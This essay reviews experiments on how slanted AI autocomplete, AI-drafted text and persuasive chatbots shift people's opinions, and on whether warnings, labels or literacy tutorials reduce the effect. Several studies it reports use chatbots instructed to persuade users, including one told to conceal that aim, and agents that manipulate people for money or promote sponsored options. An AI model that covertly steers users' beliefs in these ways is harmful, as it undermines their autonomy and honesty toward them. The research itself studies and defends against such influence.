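Tomas, who cuts and rewrites whatever the assistant offers, would probably say that the finished piece is his own because he approved everything in it. If editing protects people, it is presumably because they compare each claim with what they already think and remove what doesn't fit. To find out whether writers do this, Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just written with an opinionated autocomplete assistant. They then analysed the logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment on social media.

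### Nineteen people watch themselves write

The 19 participants, from the United States and Britain, wrote about whether social media is good for society, with an assistant that either praised or criticised it. Right afterwards, each joined a video call with a researcher, who replayed the session and paused it at moments such as when a suggestion appeared to ask what the participant had been thinking. The replay meant participants didn't have to rely on memory for what they had done, though they could still be wrong about their reasons.

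The participants began by searching their memories, as writers usually do. One thought of friends made during the pandemic, another of friendships that had ended over political arguments online. But the assistant offered a suggestion whenever they stopped typing for a second or two, and writers often stop because they are deciding what to say next. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," said one participant, a trained writer, who began typing fast to keep suggestions from appearing.

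When participants read a suggestion, they mostly asked themselves whether they agreed with it. Their standard was often low. One participant, P7, accepted sentences because they didn't contradict what P7 had been going to say. Polished prose also helped. P1 thought the vocabulary sounded like that of someone who had researched the subject, and "kinda started believing in it". Some participants came to trust the assistant so much that they pressed tab to accept a sentence before reading all of it.

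After accepting a suggestion, participants made it their own by shortening it, changing words or adding an example from their lives. P7 accepted the sentence "overall, social media is good for society" and then deleted "overall" because they were unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The remaining claim that social media is good for society hardly expresses that doubt. P7 then added a personal experience to explain why they agreed with the sentence. P15 reworded suggestions to avoid copying and said of the result, "It's the same ideas, but just written differently."

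P15 had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media. The assistant kept suggesting harms such as fake news and harassment, and P15 accepted the suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Checking whether each suggestion was true was sensible, but P15 still ended up with a different essay from the one they had meant to write.

P5 did nearly the opposite. P5 had a low opinion of social media, but the assistant praised it. P5 called the suggestions "sort of skewed in its agenda", found them annoying and decided to replace them with something much more negative. But each suggestion made P5 want to argue against the point it raised, so P5's essay still took up the assistant's topics in order to dispute them. P12 reacted in the same way.

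Rejected suggestions can also influence the tone of a text. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), an earlier study by Bhat and other colleagues, people wrote film reviews with a slanted assistant. One writer rejected many harsh suggestions, such as "the movie is just boring", but wrote milder versions of them, such as "did get boring to watch".

Bhat and colleagues call this way of working "reactive writing". The writer first judges a suggestion, then uses their own memories and opinions to elaborate on it or dispute it, rather than to come up with ideas. On this account, Tomas and Maya differ less than they seem to, because both are responding to the assistant's ideas, even though he edits the suggestions and she accepts them.

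### Why feeling in control is not enough

Participants were confident that they were in charge. When asked, P7 said the assistant had not influenced the essay, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". P2 saw that the essay had moved away from P2's initial neutral position but wasn't troubled, because it was always possible to take a sentence back.

They were right that they could reject any sentence, but they couldn't choose which sentences the assistant offered. Suppose there are ten points worth making about the road charge, five on each side, and Tomas finds three on each side convincing. The assistant offers only the five in favour. He accepts the three he agrees with, rejects the other two and ends up with a piece that makes three points for the charge and none against it. Each decision reflects his own opinion, and the two rejections may well make him feel independent.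 To restore the balance, he would have to think of the three objections himself while the assistant kept suggesting points in favour whenever he paused.

Bhat and colleagues compare this to a theory that the news media influence which subjects people think about more than what they think. The comparison also helps explain why the assistant influenced P5 despite P5's suspicion. P5 recognized the slant and endorsed none of it, but the assistant's suggestions still determined what the essay was about.

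The interviews with P1 and P5 suggest that whether this affects belief depends on what the writer does with the topic. P1 said that the suggestions "kinda convinced me that the cons are more" and described thinking less and less about the benefits, which is very close to biased scanning. P5, by contrast, spent the session thinking of objections and may have finished it with a lower opinion of social media than before. The researchers didn't measure either participant's attitude before and after the session, so both possibilities rest on what the participants said in the interviews.

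### What the logs can and can't show

To see how often suggested ideas reached people's essays, Bhat and colleagues used language models to sort the suggestions and the text of the 1,291 sessions into 20 topics, such as loneliness, addiction and global connections. Writers had an assistant in 829 sessions and wrote alone in the other 462.

Writers with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it but finished in only about 7.5 per cent less time, roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. They had suggestions on the screen for about 110 seconds. The researchers calculated that the pauses of people writing alone would have triggered suggestions for only 72 seconds, so the assisted writers evidently paused for some 40 seconds longer, probably to read and judge them. This supports the interviewees' description of where their attention went.

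The main results concern what happened after a writer saw a suggestion on a topic.

| | Whole essay | Words the writer typed |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of writing about a topic after seeing at least one suggestion on it | × 3.97 | × 1.65 |
| Extra words on the topic for each suggestion seen | 4.43 | 1.95 |

These are odds, so the effect on probabilities is smaller than it looks. If 20 per cent of writers raise a topic without seeing a suggestion about it, multiplying the odds by 3.97 raises that share to about 50 per cent, and multiplying them by 1.65 raises it to about 29 per cent. The right-hand column is the most relevant to editing because it excludes everything people accepted with the tab key. Writers typed nearly half of the extra words associated with each suggestion themselves.

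Writers may already have had these topics in mind before they saw the suggestions. An autocomplete model continues the text it receives, so a writer who has begun a sentence about loneliness is likely to get a suggestion about loneliness. Suppose that 100 of 200 writers will mention loneliness whatever the assistant does. Because of what they have already typed, 60 of them see a suggestion about it, compared with 27 of the other 100. The odds of mentioning loneliness are then 60 to 27 among those who saw such a suggestion and 40 to 73 among those who didn't. The first is about four times the second, almost exactly the ratio Bhat and colleagues found, even though the suggestions in this example influenced nobody. The figures for self-typed words have the same weakness, since they include the words that prompted the suggestions.

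Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, because the writers' own interests can't easily explain differences between the groups. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people writing alone, and people with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections and about friends and family. In the critical group, addiction and distraction made up 18.6 per cent of the suggestions and 14.5 per cent of the finished text.

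The random assignment is no longer perfect, because the researchers removed about 17 per cent of the assisted sessions but only 9 per cent of the others for damaged logs or unusual timings. Still, the exclusions would have to follow a very odd pattern to produce such large differences in topics. A more serious limit is that this comparison covers whole essays, including the text that the assistant supplied. It therefore shows that a slanted assistant changes what essays are about, but not that it changes what people write about in their own words. The evidence for the latter is that topics that appeared more often in the suggestions also took up more of the self-typed text, but this correlation could arise because some topics are popular with both people and language models. Bhat and colleagues accept that their work is "not strictly causal".

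Bhat and colleagues also traced only the topics writers covered, which don't show what the writers believed. Whether a writer argues that social media makes teenagers lonely or denies it, the essay counts as being about loneliness, so P5's objections and P15's agreement look the same in these figures. The 2023 experiment had already shown that the assistants moved opinions. The logs make it plausible that they did so partly through the choice of topics, but Bhat and colleagues did not test whether writers who took up more of the suggested topics changed their minds more.

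### Correcting a finished text

Autocomplete makes editing hard because suggestions keep interrupting writers while they are still deciding what to say. Editing should work better when people already know what they think and have a complete text in front of them. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) created these conditions in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*.

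Researchers gave each of 1,501 British adults three political propositions, such as that the country should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each one, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI model (Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT) then received the rating, the list of reasons or the paragraph, and wrote its own paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

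Participants edited only 23 per cent of the paragraphs, and most edits were small, typically leaving about 96 per cent of the text unchanged. There may have been little to correct when the model had started from a participant's own paragraph. But even when the model had received only a number and had to invent every reason, the editing rate stayed below 30 per cent, and most people let the invented reasons stand as their own.

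The participants thought the texts matched their views very well. They preferred the AI's version to their own paragraph 63 per cent of the time, and in about half of those cases they said this was because it reflected their opinion better. But about 10,000 readers who didn't know that AI was involved also rated the paragraphs, and the AI versions made the same writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident, even after the writers' edits.

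The AI's version could differ from the writer's own and still be the more faithful one, because a person who writes awkwardly may sound less sure than they are. Röttger and colleagues therefore also compared readers' impressions with what the writers had said about themselves, and found that the AI's help made them less accurate. The shift of 4.5 points is modest, but most participants had said they didn't want AI to make them look more extreme, and they had the chance to prevent it.

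*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), a smaller study, found that essays became less opinionated with AI. The share of essays that took no side on whether money leads to happiness was 68.9 per cent higher among people who relied heavily on a language model than among people who had none. This is compatible with Röttger's result, because Röttger's models had the writer's position and could exaggerate it, whereas a model that receives only a question may well give a balanced answer. If people could choose how heavily to rely on the model, those without a firm opinion may also have relied on it most. Either way, people handed in text that took a different position from the one they would have taken writing alone.

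People may edit so little because they don't know AI can distort their views. Röttger and colleagues tested this with another 669 writers, some of whom had to acknowledge a notice before they could edit. One notice said that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. None of the notices reliably changed how often people edited or which paragraph they preferred. With only about 150 to 185 writers in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but the notices clearly didn't make many people edit carefully.

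In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), academics revised abstracts of scientific papers and made substantially fewer edits to those that AI had written. The difference came mainly from properties of the text, such as how easy it was to read. Academics who trusted AI highly didn't edit its abstracts noticeably differently from the rest, but those with doctorates edited them more. This suggests that trust, as one part of a user's stance, may matter less for editing than skill at spotting flaws in fluent prose, though a study can easily miss an interaction between trust and whether AI wrote the text.

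Röttger and colleagues also found that people like some of what distorts their views. In a further experiment, the software generated several paragraphs and chose the one it predicted would appear closest to the writer's stance. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers preferred the AI's paragraph in only 48.8 per cent of cases, down from 58.9. The chosen paragraphs also sounded less confident and less clear, and writers value both confidence and clarity. Writers who judge a paragraph by whether they like it will therefore miss some distortions that they might catch by checking whether it says what they think.

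Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that participants in an online survey have little reason to work hard on a paragraph, and that people writing under their own names would probably edit more. The experiment also measured reliance, not belief shift, and the researchers didn't report asking writers to rate their agreement again after editing.

### Experiments that assign the role

Neither study compared editors with authors or critics. Several experiments have varied the role, but for other purposes.

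Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, had experts and non-experts write advertisements. Some worked alone, some used a language model as a ghostwriter that produced the text, and some used it as a sounding board that commented on what they had written. The researchers then counted the clicks each advertisement received on social media. Non-experts did better with the sounding board but gained little from the ghostwriter, which made experts' advertisements worse. Chen and Chan attribute this to anchoring, meaning that people stayed too close to the text they started from. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026), which discusses the experiment, adds that people with the ghostwriter revised their drafts less. This fits the other evidence that editors tend to keep the substance of an AI draft, but clicks don't measure whether the writers came to think better of the product.

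*Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) randomly assigned 486 people to work without AI or with one of four versions of a chatbot, including one that led the process and one that asked questions. It measured the quality and variety of people's ideas and how much they felt the ideas were their own.

*The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) describes an experiment that came closer to separating authors from editors. Its 379 participants could write alone or accept an offer to write with ChatGPT. In some offers ChatGPT helped with the participant's draft, and in others it did most of the drafting. Because participants could decline, the people in each role were partly those who didn't mind it. The researchers studied how much money people would give up for the help and how it affected their experience and performance. Some participants wrote argumentative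 essays, so the researchers could easily have added a question about their opinion on the subject before and after writing.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to write, edit or criticise AI text on a disputed question and then measured their beliefs. The closest is probably *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), which assigned 527 American Democrats and Republicans to argue either for or against their own opinion on issues such as postal voting. Most argued with a chatbot that took the other side, while 58 wrote an essay without AI. Participants stated their position on the issue before and afterwards, but this was one of the exploratory measures, not the main one.

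People who defended their own opinion against the chatbot had to criticize what it said. Their positions still moved towards the chatbot's side, by 0.43 standard deviations more than those of people who defended their opinion in an essay. They also moved 0.20 standard deviations further from their original position than people who had to argue against their own opinion, so hearing the other side's case from a chatbot apparently had more effect than having to make it. Zhu and colleagues had expected arguing for the other side to soften people's views more, as it has in classroom debates. One might also expect this from dissonance or self-perception theory, on which people come to believe what they have argued.

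But the difference of 0.20 doesn't isolate the effect of the role, because the chatbot always opposed the side the participant had to take. People defending their own opinion therefore heard arguments against it, while those attacking it heard arguments for it. Also, 17 per cent of the people assigned to argue against their own opinion didn't, which probably weakened any effect of that role. The larger figure of 0.43 comes from a comparison with only about 30 essay writers, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.8.

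Even so, the result suggests that people can be persuaded by an AI system even while arguing with it. Arguing might still reduce the effect, but to test that, the researchers would have needed another group who read the chatbot's arguments without having to answer them.

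## Warning people before they talk with a persuasive chatbot

People may resist a chatbot's arguments better if they know that someone has instructed it to change their minds. Researchers can easily test this by warning a random subset of participants and keeping the chatbot the same. The warning varies only the suspicion part of a user's stance, since participants can still choose whether to check the chatbot's claims.

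In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand report two preregistered experiments of this kind. In one, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. Before and after the conversation, they rated proposals, such as denser housing in their neighbourhood, from 0 to 100 and chose which of two non-profit groups should receive $100. In the other, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the federal minimum wage, with xAI's Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each participant's starting view, or for a randomly assigned side if that view was near the middle of the scale.

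The warning was only a few sentences long. Participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced. They also read that models sometimes make honest mistakes, but "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may emphasise one side of an issue. In the experiment on political questions, another group read the same text and also learned which side the chatbot would take.

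| Experiment and warning | Effect on attitude change (0–100 scale) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, general warning | −1.81 | −2.89 to −0.74 |
| Political questions, general warning | −3.23 | −6.51 to 0.04 |
| Political questions, general warning plus direction | −3.50 | −6.93 to −0.06 |

Naming the direction made no detectable difference (p = 0.86), though with about 400 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of two or three points. Using all the data pooled together, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1 per cent (36.8 to 59.5). Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.83 points out of 100, and the interval (−2.35 to 0.69) includes zero. The warnings seem to have made participants suspicious of the conversation they were having without much changing their view of AI in general.

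### A half or a quarter?

Orchinik and Rand also pooled the reductions in points, which gave an estimate of 2.06 (0.73 to 3.40). Unwarned participants had moved by 8.42 points on average, so by this measure the warnings removed about a quarter of the change, not half.

Both figures can be right, because unwarned people moved much further in some parts of the experiments than in others. The researchers calculated the percentage by first splitting the data into 32 cells. The housing experiment had one cell for facts and one for emotional appeals, and the other experiment had one for every combination of question and warning. In each cell, they divided the reduction by the change among comparable unwarned people. They then averaged the percentages, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

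Suppose that unwarned people moved 4 points on housing and 13 on a political question, and that the warning halved both.

| Hypothetical cell | Unwarned change | Warned change | Reduction in points | Reduction in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 4 | 2 | 2 | 50 |
| Political question | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 50 |

The average percentage is 50, but the average reduction in points will be close to 2, because a housing cell compares about 500 warned people with 500 unwarned ones, and a political cell compares about 27 with 27. If the average unwarned change counts the two cells equally, it is 8.5, and a reduction of 2 points is about a quarter of that. The real baselines must also have differed greatly, because the interval for the average unwarned change runs from 0.50 to 16.34, which is far too wide for some 1,400 people who all moved by similar amounts.

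Even so, a half is probably too high. If unwarned people moved about 13 points on the political questions, the reductions of 3.23 and 3.50 points are only about a quarter of that. Weighting percentages from small groups by their precision also tends to exaggerate the effect. For example, if the true change were 12 points without a warning and 9 with one, the true reduction would be 25 per cent. By chance, one small unwarned group might move 17 points and another 7. If the warned groups both moved 9 points, the first comparison would show a reduction of 47 per cent and the second an increase of 29 per cent. But dividing by a larger number makes a percentage look more precise, so the first result would get about twelve times the weight of the second, and the average would be a reduction of 41 per cent.

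However, the warning removed a larger share of the persuasion than the raw figures show, because the 8.42 points are not all persuasion. The chatbot nearly always argued against people's starting views, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one next time regardless. If 2 of the points came from this drift, the warning removed about a third of the rest. Warned and unwarned people should drift equally, so comparing them is still sound. The warnings reduced attitude change, probably by between a quarter and a half.

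Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, provide a cleaner estimate. Their 1,500 British participants each discussed one of 60 policies with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The chatbot argued for an assigned position whatever the participant thought, so drift towards the middle should largely cancel out. One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card with the European Union's label for AI-generated content, and a banner that repeated the message throughout the conversation. The third group's card and banner also stated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, and the card quoted those instructions, including the order to conceal the goal.

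Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the full disclosure. Compared with no notice, the disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.77 points (4.36 to 9.19), or about half. The researchers had chosen policies on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive, so there was a large effect for the warning to reduce. But the reduction was similar for the more persuadable and less persuadable halves of the policies.

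### How knowing the motive could help

Both teams based their warnings on the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994 to explain how people cope with attempts to persuade them. According to the summary in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to users' bodily signals, people reinterpret an attempt to influence them once they recognise the tactic behind it. Maya might find a traffic figure convincing until she learns that the chatbot was instructed to defend the road charge. The figure may still be true, but she now has reason to wonder which figures the chatbot left out.

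On this account, a notice helps only if it reveals a motive that people had not already guessed. That would explain why the AI label had no effect in the British experiment. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants whom they had talked to, 98 per cent of those who saw no label said an AI chatbot. Nearly all participants therefore didn't need the label to know they were talking to an AI, and it didn't disclose what the chatbot was for.

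The full disclosure did change how people approached the conversation. On a seven-point scale, participants who saw it scored 0.71 higher than the label group on awareness of the persuasion attempt, and 0.49 higher on looking for flaws and thinking of objections. They answered these questions after giving their final opinions, so some may have inferred that they had resisted from how little their opinions had changed. The transcripts are better evidence. Of those who saw the disclosure, 15.5 per cent used phrases such as "not convinced" or "I doubt" in the chat, about twice the share in the other groups. People who saw the disclosure also stayed slightly longer than those without a notice, so they didn't resist by leaving.

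Warnings don't always produce resistance. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) reports two meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of earlier experiments on warnings. Warned people resisted when the topic mattered to them or when they went on to hear the appeal. On topics they cared less about, they moved towards the expected position before hearing any argument for it. Wood and Quinn think the response depends on whether the warning threatens a person's opinion or their self-image. When it threatens their self-image, people may change their minds early to avoid looking gullible later.

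Participants in the chatbot experiments gave their final opinions after hearing the arguments, so the older findings predict that warned participants would resist persuasion. If the researchers had asked for opinions between the warning and the conversation, some warned participants might already have moved towards the chatbot's side.

### Notices that mention only AI or mistakes

The notices people see in everyday use are usually weaker than these warnings. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell users when they are interacting with an AI system, but this rule does not require them to say what the system is for.

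In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The arguments moved support by 9.74 points on average. This shift differed by 0.11 points (−1.73 to 1.96) between people who saw the AI label and people who saw no label, although over 90 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it. The researchers had corrected factual errors by hand and called the model an "expert", so a less flattering label might have had more effect.

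Labels seem to work better on pictures than on written arguments. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, people who saw a label on a post with an AI-generated image believed the post's implied claim less, by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. This difference makes sense because knowing that an AI model made a picture of a flood is a good reason to doubt that the flood happened, whereas an argument for paying student athletes is no weaker because an AI model wrote it.

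Notices that a chatbot can make mistakes have had little effect in the experiments so far. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) had 186 medical students diagnose three ambiguous cases and then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was right. The students changed their diagnosis 15.3 per cent of the time without the notice and 15.9 per cent with it. This evidence is weaker than the title suggests, because the interval around the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the notice could have halved the odds of switching or doubled them. The students also gave the advice a weight of only 0.15, against an average of about 0.30 in earlier research on advice, so there was little reliance for the notice to reduce. The trial measured whether students switched answers but not how convinced they were.

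A longer and harsher warning lowered trust without detectably lowering influence. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), people read a one-sided article, written by ChatGPT, claiming that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Some first read a 174-word warning that AI systems reproduce human biases and invent facts. They trusted AI-generated information less than people who read only the article, but the two groups' answers about the economy did not differ significantly. Other participants saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article, and it had no detectable effect on their trust or their answers.

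Orchinik and Rand found the reverse, as their warning reduced attitude change but did not change trust. One likely reason is that Spearing and colleagues described AI as fallible, whereas Orchinik and Rand said it might have an aim. Readers who know that AI sometimes invents facts still have to work out which facts in the article are invented, which is hard when the article sounds reasonable. Readers who know that the text has an aim have a reason to discount all of it. But the experiments also differed in topic and format, so nobody has isolated the effect of the wording.

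*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on how people deal with false answers from AI systems. It found that general warnings about errors had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, though few studies had tested them.

### Why a warning might work in chat and fail in autocomplete

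Participants who received a warning about a slanted autocomplete assistant shifted as much as those who didn't. Chance could explain part of the contrast with chatbots, because the autocomplete experiment was so small that it could have missed a halving of the shift. Even if warned and unwarned writers had both shifted by 0.4 standard deviations, the confidence interval would have included reductions of up to about 45 per cent. Orchinik and Rand's general warning also narrowly missed significance on the political questions (p = 0.053), even though that experiment had more people per group, and a team that had run only that experiment might have reported that the warning failed.

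The wording may have differed too, since accounts disagree on whether the autocomplete warning was about bias or, according to Scientific American, misinformation. If it was mainly about errors, its failure is consistent with the experiment by Spearing and colleagues and is little evidence of whether a warning about motive would work.

Timing seems a less likely explanation, because some people in both settings received the warning before they began, and Orchinik and Rand needed no reminder during the conversation. Still, someone talking with a chatbot has time to think of a reply after each message, whereas a writer would have to recall the warning at every pause.

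People may be able to use a warning only when they can see that someone is trying to persuade them. This is easy to see when a chatbot keeps giving reasons to oppose a higher minimum wage. But a writer who has been warned may watch for propaganda and still not recognise it in a grey autocomplete suggestion half a line long.

But chat alone doesn't make warnings effective. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked people to choose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that promoted a random fifth of the catalogue. Without a warning, 61.2 per cent chose a promoted book. Among participants who were told beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books, and who saw a "Sponsored" label on each of those books, 55.5 per cent did. The difference was not significant, and the standard errors imply an interval from a reduction of about 12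 or 13 points to an increase of about 1. Random choice would have produced 20 per cent, so a warning that halved the chatbot's influence should have cut the figure by about 20 points. This experiment, unlike the one with autocomplete, was precise enough to rule out an effect that large.

Shoppers may have had no reason to resist. A novel can be good even if its publisher paid to have it recommended, so a reader looking for a book may not mind. Someone with a view on immigration, by contrast, has an opinion to defend and probably some objections ready. If this difference matters, warnings should protect people better on questions they have already thought about than on new ones.

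Chat and autocomplete also differ in the role of the user's own writing. A warned chat user can write replies that disagree with the assistant, but with autocomplete, the act of writing may be part of what persuades people. They may change their minds because they search for points on the assistant's side, or because they infer their opinion from the essay in front of them. If so, doubting the assistant won't undo the change, because by then the argument looks like their own.

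Finally, warned people may report less change than they experienced. Someone who has just read that a chatbot has been instructed to change their opinion may not want to admit that it succeeded. Participants in the chatbot experiments could easily hide a change by repeating the answers they had given shortly before the conversation. In the autocomplete experiments, participants had given their opinions weeks earlier, so few would have remembered the exact number they gave. Warnings could therefore appear to work in the chatbot experiments but not in the autocomplete ones, even if they had no effect on beliefs in either. The e-book result is also consistent with this explanation, since participants chose a book to keep rather than only stating an opinion.

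Some of the resistance was probably real, though. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found in the transcripts that people disagreed with the chatbot before they answered the final questions, and it's hard to see why so many would argue with it just for show. Orchinik and Rand included a donation in the housing experiment, which is harder to fake than a rating, but the donation made up only a fifth of the score.

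One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Everyone would state their opinions weeks beforehand, in a survey on many subjects, so that they couldn't just repeat their answers later. The researchers would then randomly assign each person either a chatbot or an autocomplete assistant, both using the same arguments. They would also randomly give each person no warning, a warning about errors or a warning that the assistant had been instructed to persuade. If the warning about persuasion worked with both assistants and the one about errors worked with neither, the wording of the warnings would explain the puzzle. If the warning about persuasion worked only with the chatbot, the researchers could add two versions of autocomplete. One would show the suggestions in a side panel under the assistant's name, to make the persuader visible. The other would let people see the suggestions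 but not accept them, to reduce the influence of their own writing. A second survey a month later would show whether warned people had really kept their opinions or had only claimed to.

The experiment would need about 4,700 people if the warning halved a shift of 0.4 standard deviations in chat and did nothing in autocomplete. That is about 780 people in each of the six basic groups, the same number per group as for authors and editors.

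### Whether warnings also block good arguments

A warning that made people ignore everything a chatbot told them would reduce how much it manipulated them, but also how much they learned from it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, an automated fact-checker rated 95.7 per cent of the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims accurate. Their disclosure therefore halved the effect of arguments that relied mostly on true statements. People who saw the disclosure also felt they had learned somewhat less from the conversation.

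That can be reasonable. Suppose there are ten true facts about the road charge, five on each side, and a chatbot has instructions to mention only those in favour. If Tomas knows about the instructions, he should give the five facts he hears less weight than if he thought they were a fair sample. But if all ten facts favoured the charge, the chatbot would have left nothing out because of its instructions, and giving the facts less weight would leave him worse informed.

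Neither team tested whether warned people can tell these situations apart. A test would need questions on which the evidence clearly favours one side, and chatbots that argue for the right answer to some participants and the wrong one to others. A warning that improved discernment would reduce the shift towards wrong answers more than the shift towards right ones. Orchinik and Rand used issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, and leave the effect on beneficial persuasion to future work. They take the unchanged trust in AI as a sign that their warning was at least somewhat targeted. This is weak evidence, because a person can trust AI in general and still dismiss a sound argument from a chatbot they have just been warned about.

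The evidence from simpler notices is not encouraging. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that this skepticism extends to true headlines. Blanchard and colleagues also describe an experiment with 400 people in which a disclaimer and two other interventions reduced overreliance in at least some versions but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. But they also cite consumer research in which people who thought about a persuader's tactics found the persuader more credible if the tactics seemed fair. A warned user might therefore give more weight to a chatbot that openly cites good sources, although nobody seems to have tested this.

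Correcting particular claims is more selective than discrediting AI in advance, because it can leave the true parts of an argument intact. In a second experiment, Spearing and colleagues followed the article on tax cuts with a rebuttal of its misleading content. The rebuttal reduced the article's influence, and combining it with discrediting AI in advance eliminated that influence. Discrediting AI alone again did not significantly reduce it. But somebody has to find the false claims before they can be rebutted, and a chatbot can produce new arguments in every conversation.

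## Teaching people how AI works

A warning protects people in one conversation, and only if somebody already knows that the chatbot is slanted. AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI systems are made, what they do and how they fail, could protect people with any assistant, including one whose slant nobody has discovered. But teaching it takes much longer than giving a warning, so it should achieve something a warning can't.

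### Playing the part of a language model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic, a 15-minute tutorial in which people play a language model and go through three stages of its training. First they guess how a text continues, then they answer questions by imitating examples, and finally they choose between two acceptable answers to earn a higher reward. They also see examples of manipulative language, put together messages urging someone to lose weight, and learn how models use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade people.

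The researchers randomly assigned American adults to LLMimic or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then met one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children. Another tried to get money out of people by any means, without naming a cause. The third helped participants choose one of five hotels in New York and gave priority to "featured" ones. The analysis covered 274 people. Participants counted as persuaded if they agreed to pay or chose a hotel the agent was promoting.

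| Agent | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Charity appeal | 41 of 54 (75.9%) | 36 of 52 (69.2%) |
| Manipulative request for money | 11 of 34 (32.4%) | 11 of 42 (26.2%) |
| Hotel recommendation | 27 of 45 (60.0%) | 21 of 47 (44.7%) |
| All three | 79 of 133 (59.4%) | 68 of 141 (48.2%) |

After adjusting for the type of agent and participants' backgrounds, Fan and colleagues found that LLMimic lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent (p = .045). The interval runs from 1 to 66 per cent, so the tutorial may have cut the odds by two-thirds or made almost no difference. The raw counts are slightly less favourable, with an overall difference of 11 percentage points and an interval from just below zero to about 23. None of the three differences is significant alone, though all are in the same direction. This evidence is encouraging, but a second experiment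 of the same size could easily find no effect.

### Why the tutorial may have worked

Players of LLMimic rated their own AI literacy higher than people who had watched the video did, at 55.2 against 51.4 on a scale from 10 to 70. The largest gain was on a statement about being able to explain how AI is trained. But on two statements about noticing when AI influences one's decisions and preventing it from doing so, the groups differed by little more than a tenth of a point out of seven, which could easily be chance.

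Self-rated literacy did not predict who was persuaded (p = .72), although it should have if gains in literacy were what protected people. Trust in AI did not explain the effect either. It fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in both groups and did not predict persuasion.

Self-ratings may be a poor measure of what people know. It is also possible that the lesson on training contributed nothing and the whole effect came from the examples of manipulation, which would then amount to a longer version of the warning that Orchinik and Rand gave in a few sentences. Researchers could test this by comparing LLMimic with a version that leaves out persuasion and with a brief warning. Without those comparisons, the experiment gives little reason to think that knowing how a model learns to predict words makes anyone harder to persuade.

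### Resistance or discernment?

Fan and colleagues measured what people did, not what they believed. They asked participants to act as if they would pay real money, but participants knew they would not.

The tutorial reduced agreement to the charity appeal by 6.7 percentage points and to the manipulative request by 6.2. The sample was so small that the true effects could differ considerably, but these figures give no sign that players became better at telling a good cause from a scam. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that LLMimic may have made players more resistant to persuasion in general. They still see two signs that players became more discerning, but neither is convincing.

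Among people who agreed to pay anything, LLMimic players offered the charity more than the video group did (an average of $72 against $63) and offered the manipulative agent less ($43 against $61). But only 11 people in each group agreed to pay the manipulative agent, and differences of this size could be due to chance. The tutorial may also have changed who agreed to pay, so comparing only those people has the same weakness as comparing people who accepted an assistant's suggestions.

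LLMimic players also rated the hotel agent as more truthful and socially responsible, which Fan and colleagues take as a sign that players could still recognise ethical persuasion. However, the researchers measured "truthfulness" by asking whether participants felt they had enough information to decide, and "social responsibility" by asking about their attitude to AI persuasion in general. The hotel agent was also a doubtful example of ethical persuasion, so rating it highly is little evidence of good judgement. When the researchers had a model classify the agents' sentences by persuasive technique, 23 per cent of the hotel agent's sentences fell under "information bias", compared with 9 per cent of the manipulative agent's.

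### Doctors with twenty hours of training

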